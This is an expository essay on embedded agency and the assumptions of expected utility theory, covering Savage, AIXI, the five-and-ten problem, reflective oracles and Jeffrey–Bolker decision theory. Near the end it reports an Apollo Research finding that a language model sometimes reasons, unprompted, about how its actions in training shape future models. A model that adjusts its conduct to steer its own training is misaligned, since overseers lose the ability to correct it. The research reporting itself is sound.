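# Embedded agency and the assumptions of expected utility theory

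## What expected utility theory assumes about an agent

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics, statistics and much of philosophy. Its rule is to multiply the value of each possible result of an option by its probability, add up the products, and prefer the option with the largest sum. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the rule an axiomatic basis in 1944, and the statistician Leonard Savage extended it in 1954. Both theories describe an agent, meaning anything that deliberates and acts, as looking at a problem from outside. The agent has a set of options, knows what each would bring about in each circumstance, and picks one. Research on "embedded agency" examines what happens to these assumptions when the agent is itself a physical part of the world it is choosing about.

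### Lotteries and the VNM theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern (VNM) start from a fixed set of outcomes. A lottery attaches a known probability to each outcome, and the agent has preferences over all such lotteries, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four axioms for these preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
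- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the agent mixes both, in the same proportion, with any third lottery C.

By the VNM theorem, preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some function u assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales.

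A holiday example from the encyclopedia shows how utilities can be derived from preferences. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4. These utilities summarise a pattern in the traveller's preferences, and the traveller doesn't need to calculate them or know that they exist.

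The theorem covers only options whose outcomes have given probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit is not given these probabilities. She may have weather statistics, but she must still judge whether they apply to this mountain on this day.

### Savage's states, consequences and acts

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published 1954) does not take probabilities as given. It starts from states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a person making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth beside it that may be rotten.

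| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg lost | five-egg omelette |

Savage proved that if a person's preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, they determine a single probability function P over states and a utility function u over consequences. The person prefers an act f with a higher expected utility U(f), which is the sum over all states s of P(s) · u(f(s)). The probabilities are derived from the preferences, so someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails must think heads more likely. In the omelette example, suppose a six-egg omelette is worth 10, a five-egg omelette 8, and no omelette 0, and that having to wash the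 saucer subtracts 1. If the sixth egg is rotten with probability p, breaking it into the bowl has expected utility 10(1 − p) and breaking it into the saucer has 9(1 − p) + 7p, so the saucer is better than the bowl when p exceeds 1/8.

Savage allowed for a cook who does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette by expanding the list of states to four, pairing the two conditions of the egg with the two possible answers to that question. The cook's ignorance about what an act does becomes ignorance about which state the world is in, so the act is still a function from states to outcomes. The act must also not influence the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit, who cannot use "how long I live" as the state because smoking affects it. The state has to be something like how the body tends to react to smoke.

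Savage saw that his scheme, taken literally, requires a person to survey every policy for the rest of their life against every possible history of the universe and settle on one now. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way. Instead, they cut out a "small world", a simplified problem with few enough states and acts for the theory to apply. The consequences in a small world are not really final. In one of Savage's examples, a man named Jones chooses between a sedan and a convertible at the same price. "Owning the convertible" is a consequence in this small world, but how good it is depends on whether Jones ever gets his long holiday somewhere warm.

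Savage could give no complete rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, went further, arguing that people construct their small worlds and that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy. It compares the problem at hand with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be a good one. So the difficulty of an agent too small for its world was in the literature long before anyone wrote about embedded agents. Using small worlds handles this difficulty by leaving the most demanding step, framing the problem, outside the theory.

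### Alexei, Emmy and AIXI

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, released *Embedded Agency* online in October 2018 and as a paper in February 2019, and substantially revised both versions in August 2020. The paper (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) builds its argument around two cartoon characters.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game it might be. He is uncertain only about which game he is playing, not about how a given game would respond to a given input. He does not need to think about himself, since he does not appear in the game.

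Emmy is part of the world she is trying to improve, so she has no separate function to feed inputs into. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that world. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, let alone one for every way it might be. Because she is made of the same material as everything else, she can change herself, for better or worse, and parts of her may come to work against the rest.

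The formal counterpart of Alexei is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In each round, AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing what it has seen so far. Each program's weight halves with every additional bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected total reward up to a fixed horizon. This expectation averages over what the weighted programs would send back and assumes that AIXI will also choose its later actions in the best way. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment, but it is itself uncomputable, so it could never be one of the environments it considers. Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this type "dualistic" because they are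 separate from the environment and interact with it only through set channels.

An embedded agent differs in four respects:

- It has no well-defined input and output channels.
- It is smaller than its environment.
- It can reason about itself and improve itself.
- It consists of parts similar to the rest of the environment.

These properties are related. An agent can improve itself because it has parts it can rearrange. An environment much larger than the agent may also contain copies of it, and if it does, it is unclear where the agent's output channel ends.

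Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent has to solve several problems that are different in kind from AIXI's, and that an approximation to AIXI requiring less computation would not solve them either. They explicitly reject the reading that their complaint is about how much computation AIXI needs. They accept idealisations that nobody could execute, provided these help explain the thing idealised.

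### Where the assumptions enter

Four of the assumptions that suit Alexei also appear in expected utility theory, though not all of them as axioms.

| Assumption | In VNM | In Savage | For an embedded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes are fixed in advance | The set of outcomes from which all lotteries draw | The set of consequences, each complete in every respect that matters | It cannot list outcomes in full detail, and it may later think of new ones |
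| The result is a function of the act | Not an axiom; needed to match each action with a lottery | The definition of an act | Its action is a fact inside the world, so it has no ready-made function to maximise (the five-and-ten problem) |
| The true world is among the hypotheses (realizability) | Not an axiom; the probabilities are given | One of the states is the true one, by definition | None of the detailed models it can hold is exactly right |
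| Logical omniscience | Not an axiom; needed to know which lottery an action amounts to | A presupposition about the person's reasoning | It never finishes working out what follows from its beliefs |

Logical omniscience is the least visible of these assumptions in VNM. An agent could have flawless preferences between lotteries and still not know which lottery it faced. For example, suppose a ticket pays $100 if the ten-thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7. Logic alone fixes the digit, so the ticket is worth either a sure $100 or a sure nothing, and an agent that knew all the consequences of its beliefs would know which. Anyone who has not done the calculation would like to treat the ticket as a one-in-ten chance, but the axioms do not justify this. Savage acknowledged that the person in his theory cannot be uncertain about a decidable mathematical proposition and could recite digits of π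 on demand. He doubted that a truly formal theory of the probability of mathematical conjectures was possible.

*Embedded Agency* does not itself make the table's connection between embedded agency and the classical theorems of expected utility. Neither its reference list nor the reading list for the online version by Demski and Garrabrant includes von Neumann and Morgenstern or Savage. The closest entry is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on why coherent decisions imply consistent utilities. The paper's targets are arg max (picking whichever action scores highest under a known function), Bayesian updating over a set of complete hypotheses, and AIXI. Later writers drew the link to the classical theorems. In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) hold that a framework for an agent inside nature should let it form beliefs about its own acts and should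 not make it evaluate things it considers impossible. They argue that Savage's framework fails both tests because it gives the agent no probabilities for its own acts and demands preferences over acts the agent believes could never occur.

Demski and Garrabrant are concerned that the basic concepts people use to think about agency do not carry over to the realistic case, and that developers of powerful systems would be badly placed if they still relied on those concepts. They write that in most cases they are not trying to directly link a research problem to a specific AI failure, and they do not imagine a future system causing harm because it is "bad at counterfactuals".

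### Three senses of "breakdown"

A claim that the VNM theorem "breaks down" for real agents can mean that an axiom is violated, that the objects the theorem requires are unavailable, or that the argument for obeying the axioms fails. These three claims require different evidence.

An agent can violate an axiom for reasons unrelated to embeddedness. The economist Maurice Allais produced the best-known case in 1953. In one version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2–34 and $2,400 on the rest. When the prize on tickets 35–100 is changed to nothing in both options, many of the same people prefer the gamble. This switch violates the independence axiom, because tickets 35–100 pay the same in both options before and after the change.

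The axioms apply to preferences over lotteries, so when an agent has no lotteries to compare, the axioms are neither satisfied nor violated. If Emmy, the embedded agent, cannot say what would follow from an action she is not going to take, she has no lottery to assign to that action and so cannot rank it against others. Most of the problems in *Embedded Agency* affect expected utility theory in this way.

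The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent who breaks them can lose for certain. In a "money pump", for example, someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Starting with A, they trade it for B, then B for C, then pay a little to get A back, and end up where they began with less money. A Dutch book does the same with beliefs, using a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee a loss. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain also 0.6 will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't, spending $1.20 to receive $1. Embeddedness weakens this argument too. As Demski and Garrabrant note, an agent can rule out every Dutch book only if it knows all the consequences of its beliefs; otherwise someone who has worked out different consequences can build one against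 it.

An exchange of December 2024 on the forum LessWrong shows how easily these senses run together. Salamon (2024), in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, asked whether every capable mind tends to become an agent with a fixed utility function that it always maximises. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, suspected not. Oliver Habryka, who heads the team that runs the forum, replied that the standard Dutch-book arguments seemed a good reason to be VNM-rational. Salamon answered with four assumptions that she took to lie behind the theorem's use:

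- Nothing outside the agent rewards or punishes it for how its mind runs, and keeping control of that mind costs nothing.
- Independence holds.
- The agent cares only about the external world, and not about how it makes its decisions.
- The agent can reliably connect its actions with the external outcomes it wants.

Habryka objected that the axioms rely only on independence. Habryka sees VNM rationality as a test, roughly "can you be dutch booked?", rather than a design for a mind. An agent can pass this test even if it responds to outside incentives and has no access to its own utility function.

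Habryka is right about the wording of the axioms. But Salamon replies that it is hard to interpret "preferences over lotteries" without a persisting mind that assigns probabilities and connects them to actions. Her reply concerns the objects the axioms apply to rather than the axioms themselves, and the Dutch-book test does not answer it, because a bookmaker can exploit only an agent that recognises the bets on offer and has some stable attitude to what they pay. Her point about outside incentives belongs to the argument for obeying the axioms. If a mind gains allies or resources by being a certain sort of mind, those gains may outweigh what it loses to a money pump. Caring about the decision process is the easiest of the four to accommodate in the theory, because one can include the process in the description of the outcome. But another participant pointed out that with enough freedom to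 redescribe outcomes, one can find a utility function for any pattern of behaviour, so the theorem rules nothing out.

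## An agent that appears in its own model of the world

An agent that knows its own program can sometimes work out what it will do. To apply expected utility theory, it must compare the results of several acts, only one of which it will perform. For an agent outside the world, like Alexei, the other acts are other inputs to a function, but an embedded agent has to determine what would happen if it took an action that, as far as it can tell, it won't take.

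### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with a choice that ought to be trivial. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets.

A common way to evaluate an act A is to condition on it, using P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A) as the probability of each result B. But if the agent is certain that it will take the $10, the probability that it takes the $5 is 0, and every probability conditional on taking the $5 is 0/0, which is undefined. Standard Bayesian theory makes this certainty hard to avoid, since a logically omniscient agent that knows its source code also knows what the code will output. An agent without logical omniscience can still have this problem, because it may work out its own action.

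An agent that reasons by logical proof does not have to divide by anything, but it can go wrong in a more surprising way. Demski and Garrabrant describe two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's source code:

- The universe, U, outputs 10 if the agent outputs 10, and 5 if the agent outputs 5.
- The agent, A, spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A outputs 5 then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10 then U outputs y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

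Surprisingly, if the agent searches for long enough, it always finds a proof that $5 is better, and so takes the $5 instead of the default $10. The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove that P is true whenever P is provable, then it can prove P. In symbols, this is □(□P → P) → □P, where □P means "P is provable".

Let P be the sentence "if A outputs 5 then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10 then U outputs 0". The argument then runs as follows:

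1. Suppose that P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent outputs 5.
3. The universe therefore outputs 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not output 10. In logic, an "if … then" sentence with a false first part is true whatever its second part, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The formal system can carry out steps 1–4 itself, which means that it can prove □P → P.
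6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical mistake, and P is true. But the second half of P is true only because the agent does not take the $10, so P is useless as a guide to action. The agent has not violated any axiom of expected utility theory either. It prefers more money to less, but it has matched an act with the wrong lottery.

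Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making 10 the default and 5 the response to a proof. A fairer agent would search for a proof of what both acts lead to, shortest proofs first, and then take the better act. In the simple universe above, it takes the $10 because the honest proof is very short. But suppose someone replaces the universe with a program that behaves identically but is harder to predict. The honest proof has to work through the complicated program. The spurious proof doesn't, so it hardly gets longer, and the agent finds it first.

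A spurious counterfactual is an agent's false belief that an action would turn out badly, held only because the agent will not take that action. The term also covers agents that don't use proofs. Once an agent has judged an action bad, it avoids the action and may never get the evidence that would correct the judgment. More thinking doesn't help the proof-searching agent either, because its proof is valid.

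People don't have this trouble. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may find it absurd to imagine taking the $5, since they would have to be blind to do it, but this does no harm because they are taking the larger bill. A formal agent can instead take the $5, know that it is taking it, and make absurd predictions about what would happen if it took the $10.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that it is obvious only from outside the problem that taking the $10 yields $10. Whoever describes the problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, and can imagine putting different agents in its place. Savage's definition of an act as a function from states to consequences assumes the same separation. The agent cannot observe this function from inside, because it sees only what follows from the act it performs. The example matters to Demski and Garrabrant because the confusion persists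 even when the world is fully known and the only task is to pick the larger sum.

### Uncertainty and forced exploration

No real agent is completely certain of its own action. An agent may know its source code perfectly and still be unsure whether its hardware will run the code correctly. If it assigns every act some positive probability, conditioning on an act never produces 0/0.

This repair is too weak to remove spurious counterfactuals. An agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can often go through the same proof for the case in which it does. A conditional probability can also be well defined and still give bad advice. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and it would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. Suppose, for illustration, that the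 left path is worth 5 and the right path is worth 10 to a healthy agent, but a damaged agent can expect −100. If the agent goes right only when damaged, its expected utility conditional on going right is −100, so it goes left. This estimate is accurate, but only because a healthy agent that reasons this way never goes right.

A stronger repair is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each available action with some small probability, whatever it believes about the results. If it faces similar choices often enough, it collects real data about every action and can learn realistic counterfactuals. The agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore, because it could then treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One implementation is a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure which one it will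 take.

Exploration shows the agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an explorer applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer, who is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code, wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. A theft that results from a rare random choice may be impossible to foresee, or may seem not worth punishing as a one-off. The agent could therefore conclude from its exploration data that stealing is worthwhile, even though an applicant with a policy of stealing would not get the job.

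### Learning when no hypothesis is true

The difficulties so far would arise even if the agent knew everything else about its world. An embedded agent is usually also too small to include the true environment among its hypotheses, so it lacks realizability.

Bayesian learning is still useful without realizability. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of each hypothesis as an expert and its probability as the agent's trust in that expert. Suppose a hypothesis h has prior probability π(h) and gives probability h(e) to the evidence e that the agent observes. The agent's prediction is a weighted average over all its hypotheses, so it gives e a probability of at least π(h) · h(e). Predictions can be scored by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability assigned to what happened, so giving a fair coin toss even odds results in a loss of one bit. Over the whole history, the agent's total loss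 exceeds that of h by at most log₂(1/π(h)). For a hypothesis with a prior of 1/1024, that is 10 bits, which over 10,000 observations averages to a thousandth of a bit per observation.

This calculation holds even if h is false. AIXI averages over all computable environments, so in the long run it predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, even in a world that is not computable.

Other guarantees fail. The agent's probabilities may oscillate forever and may be badly calibrated, so things it considers 70% likely need not happen 70% of the time. Its estimates of averages and hidden quantities can be wrong, and it may not identify what causes what. Suppose, for example, that a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that heads has a probability of 1/3 or of 2/3, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail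 halves them. When heads lead by ten, the agent is more than 99.9% sure of 2/3, and when tails lead by ten, it is equally sure of 1/3. A fair coin will keep producing both leads forever. Throughout, the agent's total loss stays within one bit of that of its better hypothesis.

The guarantees about actions are also lost because, as Demski and Garrabrant report, the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. One of these results, that AIXI gets the highest expected reward if its environment is drawn from its prior, is nearly true by definition. Good prediction is not enough for good action because the loss limit covers only predictions of observations the agent actually receives, while choosing well also depends on predictions about actions it does not take, as in the five-and-ten problem.

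### Reflective oracles

With several agents, realizability may be contradictory as well as unrealistic. If two rock-paper-scissors players both try to win and can each predict the other better than chance, their predictions undermine each other. The corresponding requirement in game theory is called a "grain of truth", which means that each player must give positive probability to what the other will actually do.

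Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, show how easily the grain of truth condition can fail in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any beliefs about such an opponent is another strategy of the same type, so both players have a grain of truth. If they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response falls outside the set. Adding that response to the set changes the players' beliefs, which changes the best response again.

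AIXI is an extreme case of this problem. Because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not, none of them describes an environment that contains AIXI or another agent like it. Giving AIXI more computing power does not help if its hypotheses stay weaker than the agent that considers them.

Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, put the agent and its hypotheses on the same level. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Normally it answers questions only about programs that cannot consult it. Questions about programs that can consult it require a stronger oracle, and so on without end. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult that same oracle. Each question has the form "does program T, on input x, output 1 with probability greater than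 p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. It has similar freedom when the program might never produce an output.

Leike and colleagues demonstrate this with a program built to cause a paradox. The program queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answers yes, the program outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program outputs 1, so either answer is false. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes or no with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case. Playing each move of rock-paper-scissors with probability 1/3 removes the contradiction in the same way.

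With such an oracle, Leike and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses of Bayesian agents that consider the whole class. They also prove that some reflective oracle is "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, though one never knows how close the current guess is.

A grain of truth still does not guarantee good behaviour in an unknown environment. If a single mistake can do permanent damage, a Bayesian agent may avoid actions it believes to be dangerous and never find out that they are safe. Leike and colleagues get a better result for agents that use Thompson sampling, which pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act as if it were true. These agents explore enough to approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing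 only their own strategy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) later used the same machinery to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. All these agents have unlimited computing power and know every consequence of their beliefs, so reflective oracles handle self-reference but not logical uncertainty.

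### Agents that predict their own actions

A more direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions along with everything else. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies such an agent, called joint AIXI. It treats its history as a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts (observations and rewards) and looks for programs that could have generated the whole sequence.

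Wyeth and Hutter's negative result uses almost the simplest environment possible. The agent outputs 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same digit as the reward, a pattern a person would spot after a few rounds. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI's model assigns to the correct reward does not converge to 1.

The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and the sequence of actions that causes the failure has to be uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter assume this worst case because joint AIXI's own choices come from a process outside its hypotheses, so they have no useful guarantee about what those choices will be. They do not know whether the agent would produce such a sequence itself. The failure also depends on the distribution that joint AIXI uses, which reserves some probability for the sequence stopping. If one rescales the probabilities of the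 possible next symbols so that they add up to 1, the model learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, even with adversarial actions. It is not known whether this extends to environments with chance in them. The result therefore confirms that the usual guarantees do not carry over to joint AIXI, but leaves open whether it would behave badly in practice. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective oracles an excellent approach that avoids the problem, but with the serious limitation that the agent's computation is unbounded.

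Including one's own actions in the model also changes what counts as a good choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, and treats the choice as an intervention that leaves everything it does not cause unchanged. The two disagree in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. In the version that Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use, the payoffs to the agent are:

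| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

A causal reasoner defects, because defecting yields 1 more whatever the twin does. An evidential reasoner cooperates, because the twin will do the same as it does, so cooperating gives a payoff of 2 and defecting gives 1. Random exploration would mislead an agent here as it misled the security guard. If the agent defects by chance while its twin deliberately cooperates, it receives 3, a result it could never get by deciding to defect.

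Meulemans and colleagues build agents that reason evidentially. Each hypothesis an agent considers is a "universe" that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent therefore updates on what it does as well as what it sees, and can treat its own choice as evidence of how similar agents will choose.

In one of their examples, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy, but each gives this a prior probability α. With the payoffs above, cooperating has the higher evidential value once an agent's probability that the other player is a copy exceeds 1/2. If α is 0.3, both start by defecting. Each round in which their actions match is evidence that the other player is a copy, since an unrelated player would match only by chance. The agents switch to cooperating once the prior probability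 that an unrelated player would have defected in every round so far falls below 3/7. If α is too small relative to the probability that such a player defects forever, they never switch. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses supports a large α, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

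Meulemans and colleagues' main theorem for repeated games concerns a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs match what actually happens. The theorem guarantees that the agents eventually come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. It assumes a grain of truth. It also assumes a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent's model gives positive probability to every action after every history. This second assumption rules out the 0/0 of the five-and-ten problem, where the probabilities conditional on some actions are undefined.

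Spurious counterfactuals are harder to exclude. The equilibrium requires an agent's beliefs to match what happens, which barely constrains its beliefs about acts it never performs. Meulemans and colleagues note that conventional Bayesian agents may be convinced that any departure from their current policy would be disastrous, and so never test that belief. The paper also constructs a class of hypotheses that supplies the grain of truth, using reflective oracles or a new device of the same kind. Like AIXI, the resulting agents are idealized and have no limit on computation.

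Meulemans and colleagues present their agents as an idealised model of current systems, because a language model that acts as an agent also predicts actions and observations in one stream. This resemblance does not give a language model the grain of truth or the unlimited computation that the theorems need. Still, there is some evidence that deployed models can take their own place in the world into account. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety lab Apollo Research, report that this language model occasionally reasons about how its actions will shape future models. In some transcripts it considers that a misaligned action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. Nobody had prompted it to do so, and the test environments did not mention training. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit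 grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. The transcripts show that a model can treat its own behaviour as affecting what later models will be like, which a dualistic agent such as AIXI cannot represent. They are not evidence that its beliefs about itself are accurate or consistent, or that it has a sound way to judge the consequences of actions it does not take.

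## Jeffrey–Bolker: preferences over propositions

An agent that appears in its own model needs beliefs about its own acts, and Savage's framework doesn't represent them. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a decision theory that does, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms soon afterwards. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework treats acts, states and consequences all as propositions, and the agent has preferences about which propositions are true.

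### Reductive utility

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, recommends the framework as an alternative to a view that the essay calls "reductive utility". This view has three parts:

- A possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and an agent's beliefs are about which world is the actual one.
- The agent's preferences come from a utility function that gives each world a number.
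- A program can calculate that number, to any accuracy, from a description of the world.

Demski concedes that this may be a straw man, since hardly anyone has defended all of it in writing. None of it follows from Savage's theory, in which a consequence can be as ordinary as a six-egg omelette. But if states and consequences must be complete descriptions, physics is the obvious place to look for them, and it is natural to suppose an agent can compute the function it maximises.

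On this view, the utility function of someone who cares about beauty must contain a beauty detector that works on particle positions. This leads to a problem called an ontological crisis when the agent's theory of physics changes. If the agent has always described worlds as arrangements of particles and then learns that the world consists of quantum fields, its utility function, which takes particle arrangements as input, has nothing left to evaluate. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents and reviewed Demski's essay, agrees that the problem is real and writes that it seems more natural to specify preferences in terms of the things the agent cares about, such as human welfare or paperclips.

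### Probability and desirability

Jeffrey and Bolker start from the propositions an agent can entertain, such as "it rains" or "I take the bus". If X and Y are in the collection, so are "not X", "X and Y" and "X or Y", which makes the collection a Boolean algebra. Bolker's main theorem also requires the algebra to be complete and atomless. In a complete algebra, any set of propositions, even an infinite one, has a disjunction (an "or" statement) in the algebra. In an atomless algebra, one can always divide a proposition into more specific ones.

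Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates the second property with one of Savage's consequences, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer may or may not get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown. The division never ends, so the algebra contains no complete worlds and no final outcomes. The value of the swim always depends on what the agent believes about the details left unspecified, just as the value of Jones's convertible depended on his holiday.

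Each proposition X has a probability P(X), which is positive unless X is a contradiction, and a desirability U(X), which is how good it would be to learn that X is true. If X and Y cannot both be true, then

U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Suppose that a swim without cramp has probability 0.18 and desirability 10, and a swim with cramp has probability 0.02 and desirability −50. The desirability of a swim is then the probability-weighted average, (0.18 × 10 − 0.02 × 50) / 0.2 = 4. The numerator is the sum over the two cases of V(X) = P(X)U(X), where P is probability and U is desirability. V is a signed measure, which means that it adds up over incompatible propositions, as probability does, but can be negative.

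As in the older theories, P and U come from the agent's preferences. Bolker proved that a suitable pair exists whenever the agent's ranking of propositions is complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfies two more axioms.

The first axiom is averaging, which requires a disjunction of two incompatible propositions to lie between them in the ranking. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of someone who would rather visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology than the Getty Museum. The news that they will visit one or the other should be worse than news of the first and better than news of the second. Averaging is weaker than the independence axiom, which covers mixtures in any proportion, because the probabilities of the two propositions fix the proportions in a disjunction.

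The second axiom, impartiality, concerns a test for equal probability. Take two incompatible propositions A and B with desirability 0, and a third, C, with desirability 10. If A, B and C all have probability 0.2, then "A or C" and "B or C" both have desirability 5. If B has probability 0.3 instead, the desirability of "B or C" falls to 4. So the agent is indifferent between the two disjunctions only if A and B are equally likely. Impartiality requires the result of the test to be the same whichever C one uses. Broome finds it unsatisfactory that nobody can explain the axiom without presupposing the expected utility formula it is supposed to support, but adds that one of Savage's postulates has the same defect. In *The Logic of Decision*, notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) called impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

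The conditions on the algebra are also demanding. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, point out that there is essentially only one complete atomless algebra of the kind Bolker uses, which limits where the theorem applies. The framework does not require an agent to consider complete worlds, but the theorem still gives it opinions on infinitely many propositions, because every atomless algebra is infinite. An agent smaller than its world cannot store these propositions one by one.

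### Richness and austerity

Herrmann and colleagues call their two requirements "richness" (the model includes every proposition the agent can consider, including those about itself) and "austerity" (it includes only what the agent thinks possible).

Savage's framework violates austerity because his theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every function from states to consequences. One such function yields nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. The agent has to rank this "act" even if it is sure that the weather has no such effects.

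The omelette example has the same problem in a milder form. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, observe that Savage's proof needs a "constant act" for every consequence, one that produces it in every state. For the six-egg omelette, this act must produce a good six-egg omelette even when one of the six eggs is rotten. The cook can imagine such an act, but must also take it seriously enough to rank it alongside the real options.

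Gaifman and Liu repair this inside Savage's theory. They prove that two constant acts are enough if the agent is not indifferent between them. The theory then assigns a utility to every consequence that some act has a non-zero chance of producing, and it covers all acts with finitely many possible results. They consider this enough for any real decision. Their repair removes the miraculous omelette but keeps Savage's rule that any two acts can be combined into a new act that matches the first in some states and the second in the rest. The cook must therefore still rank "break the egg into the bowl if it is good, throw it away if it is rotten", an act nobody can carry out without knowing whether the egg is good. The agent still has no probabilities for its own acts.

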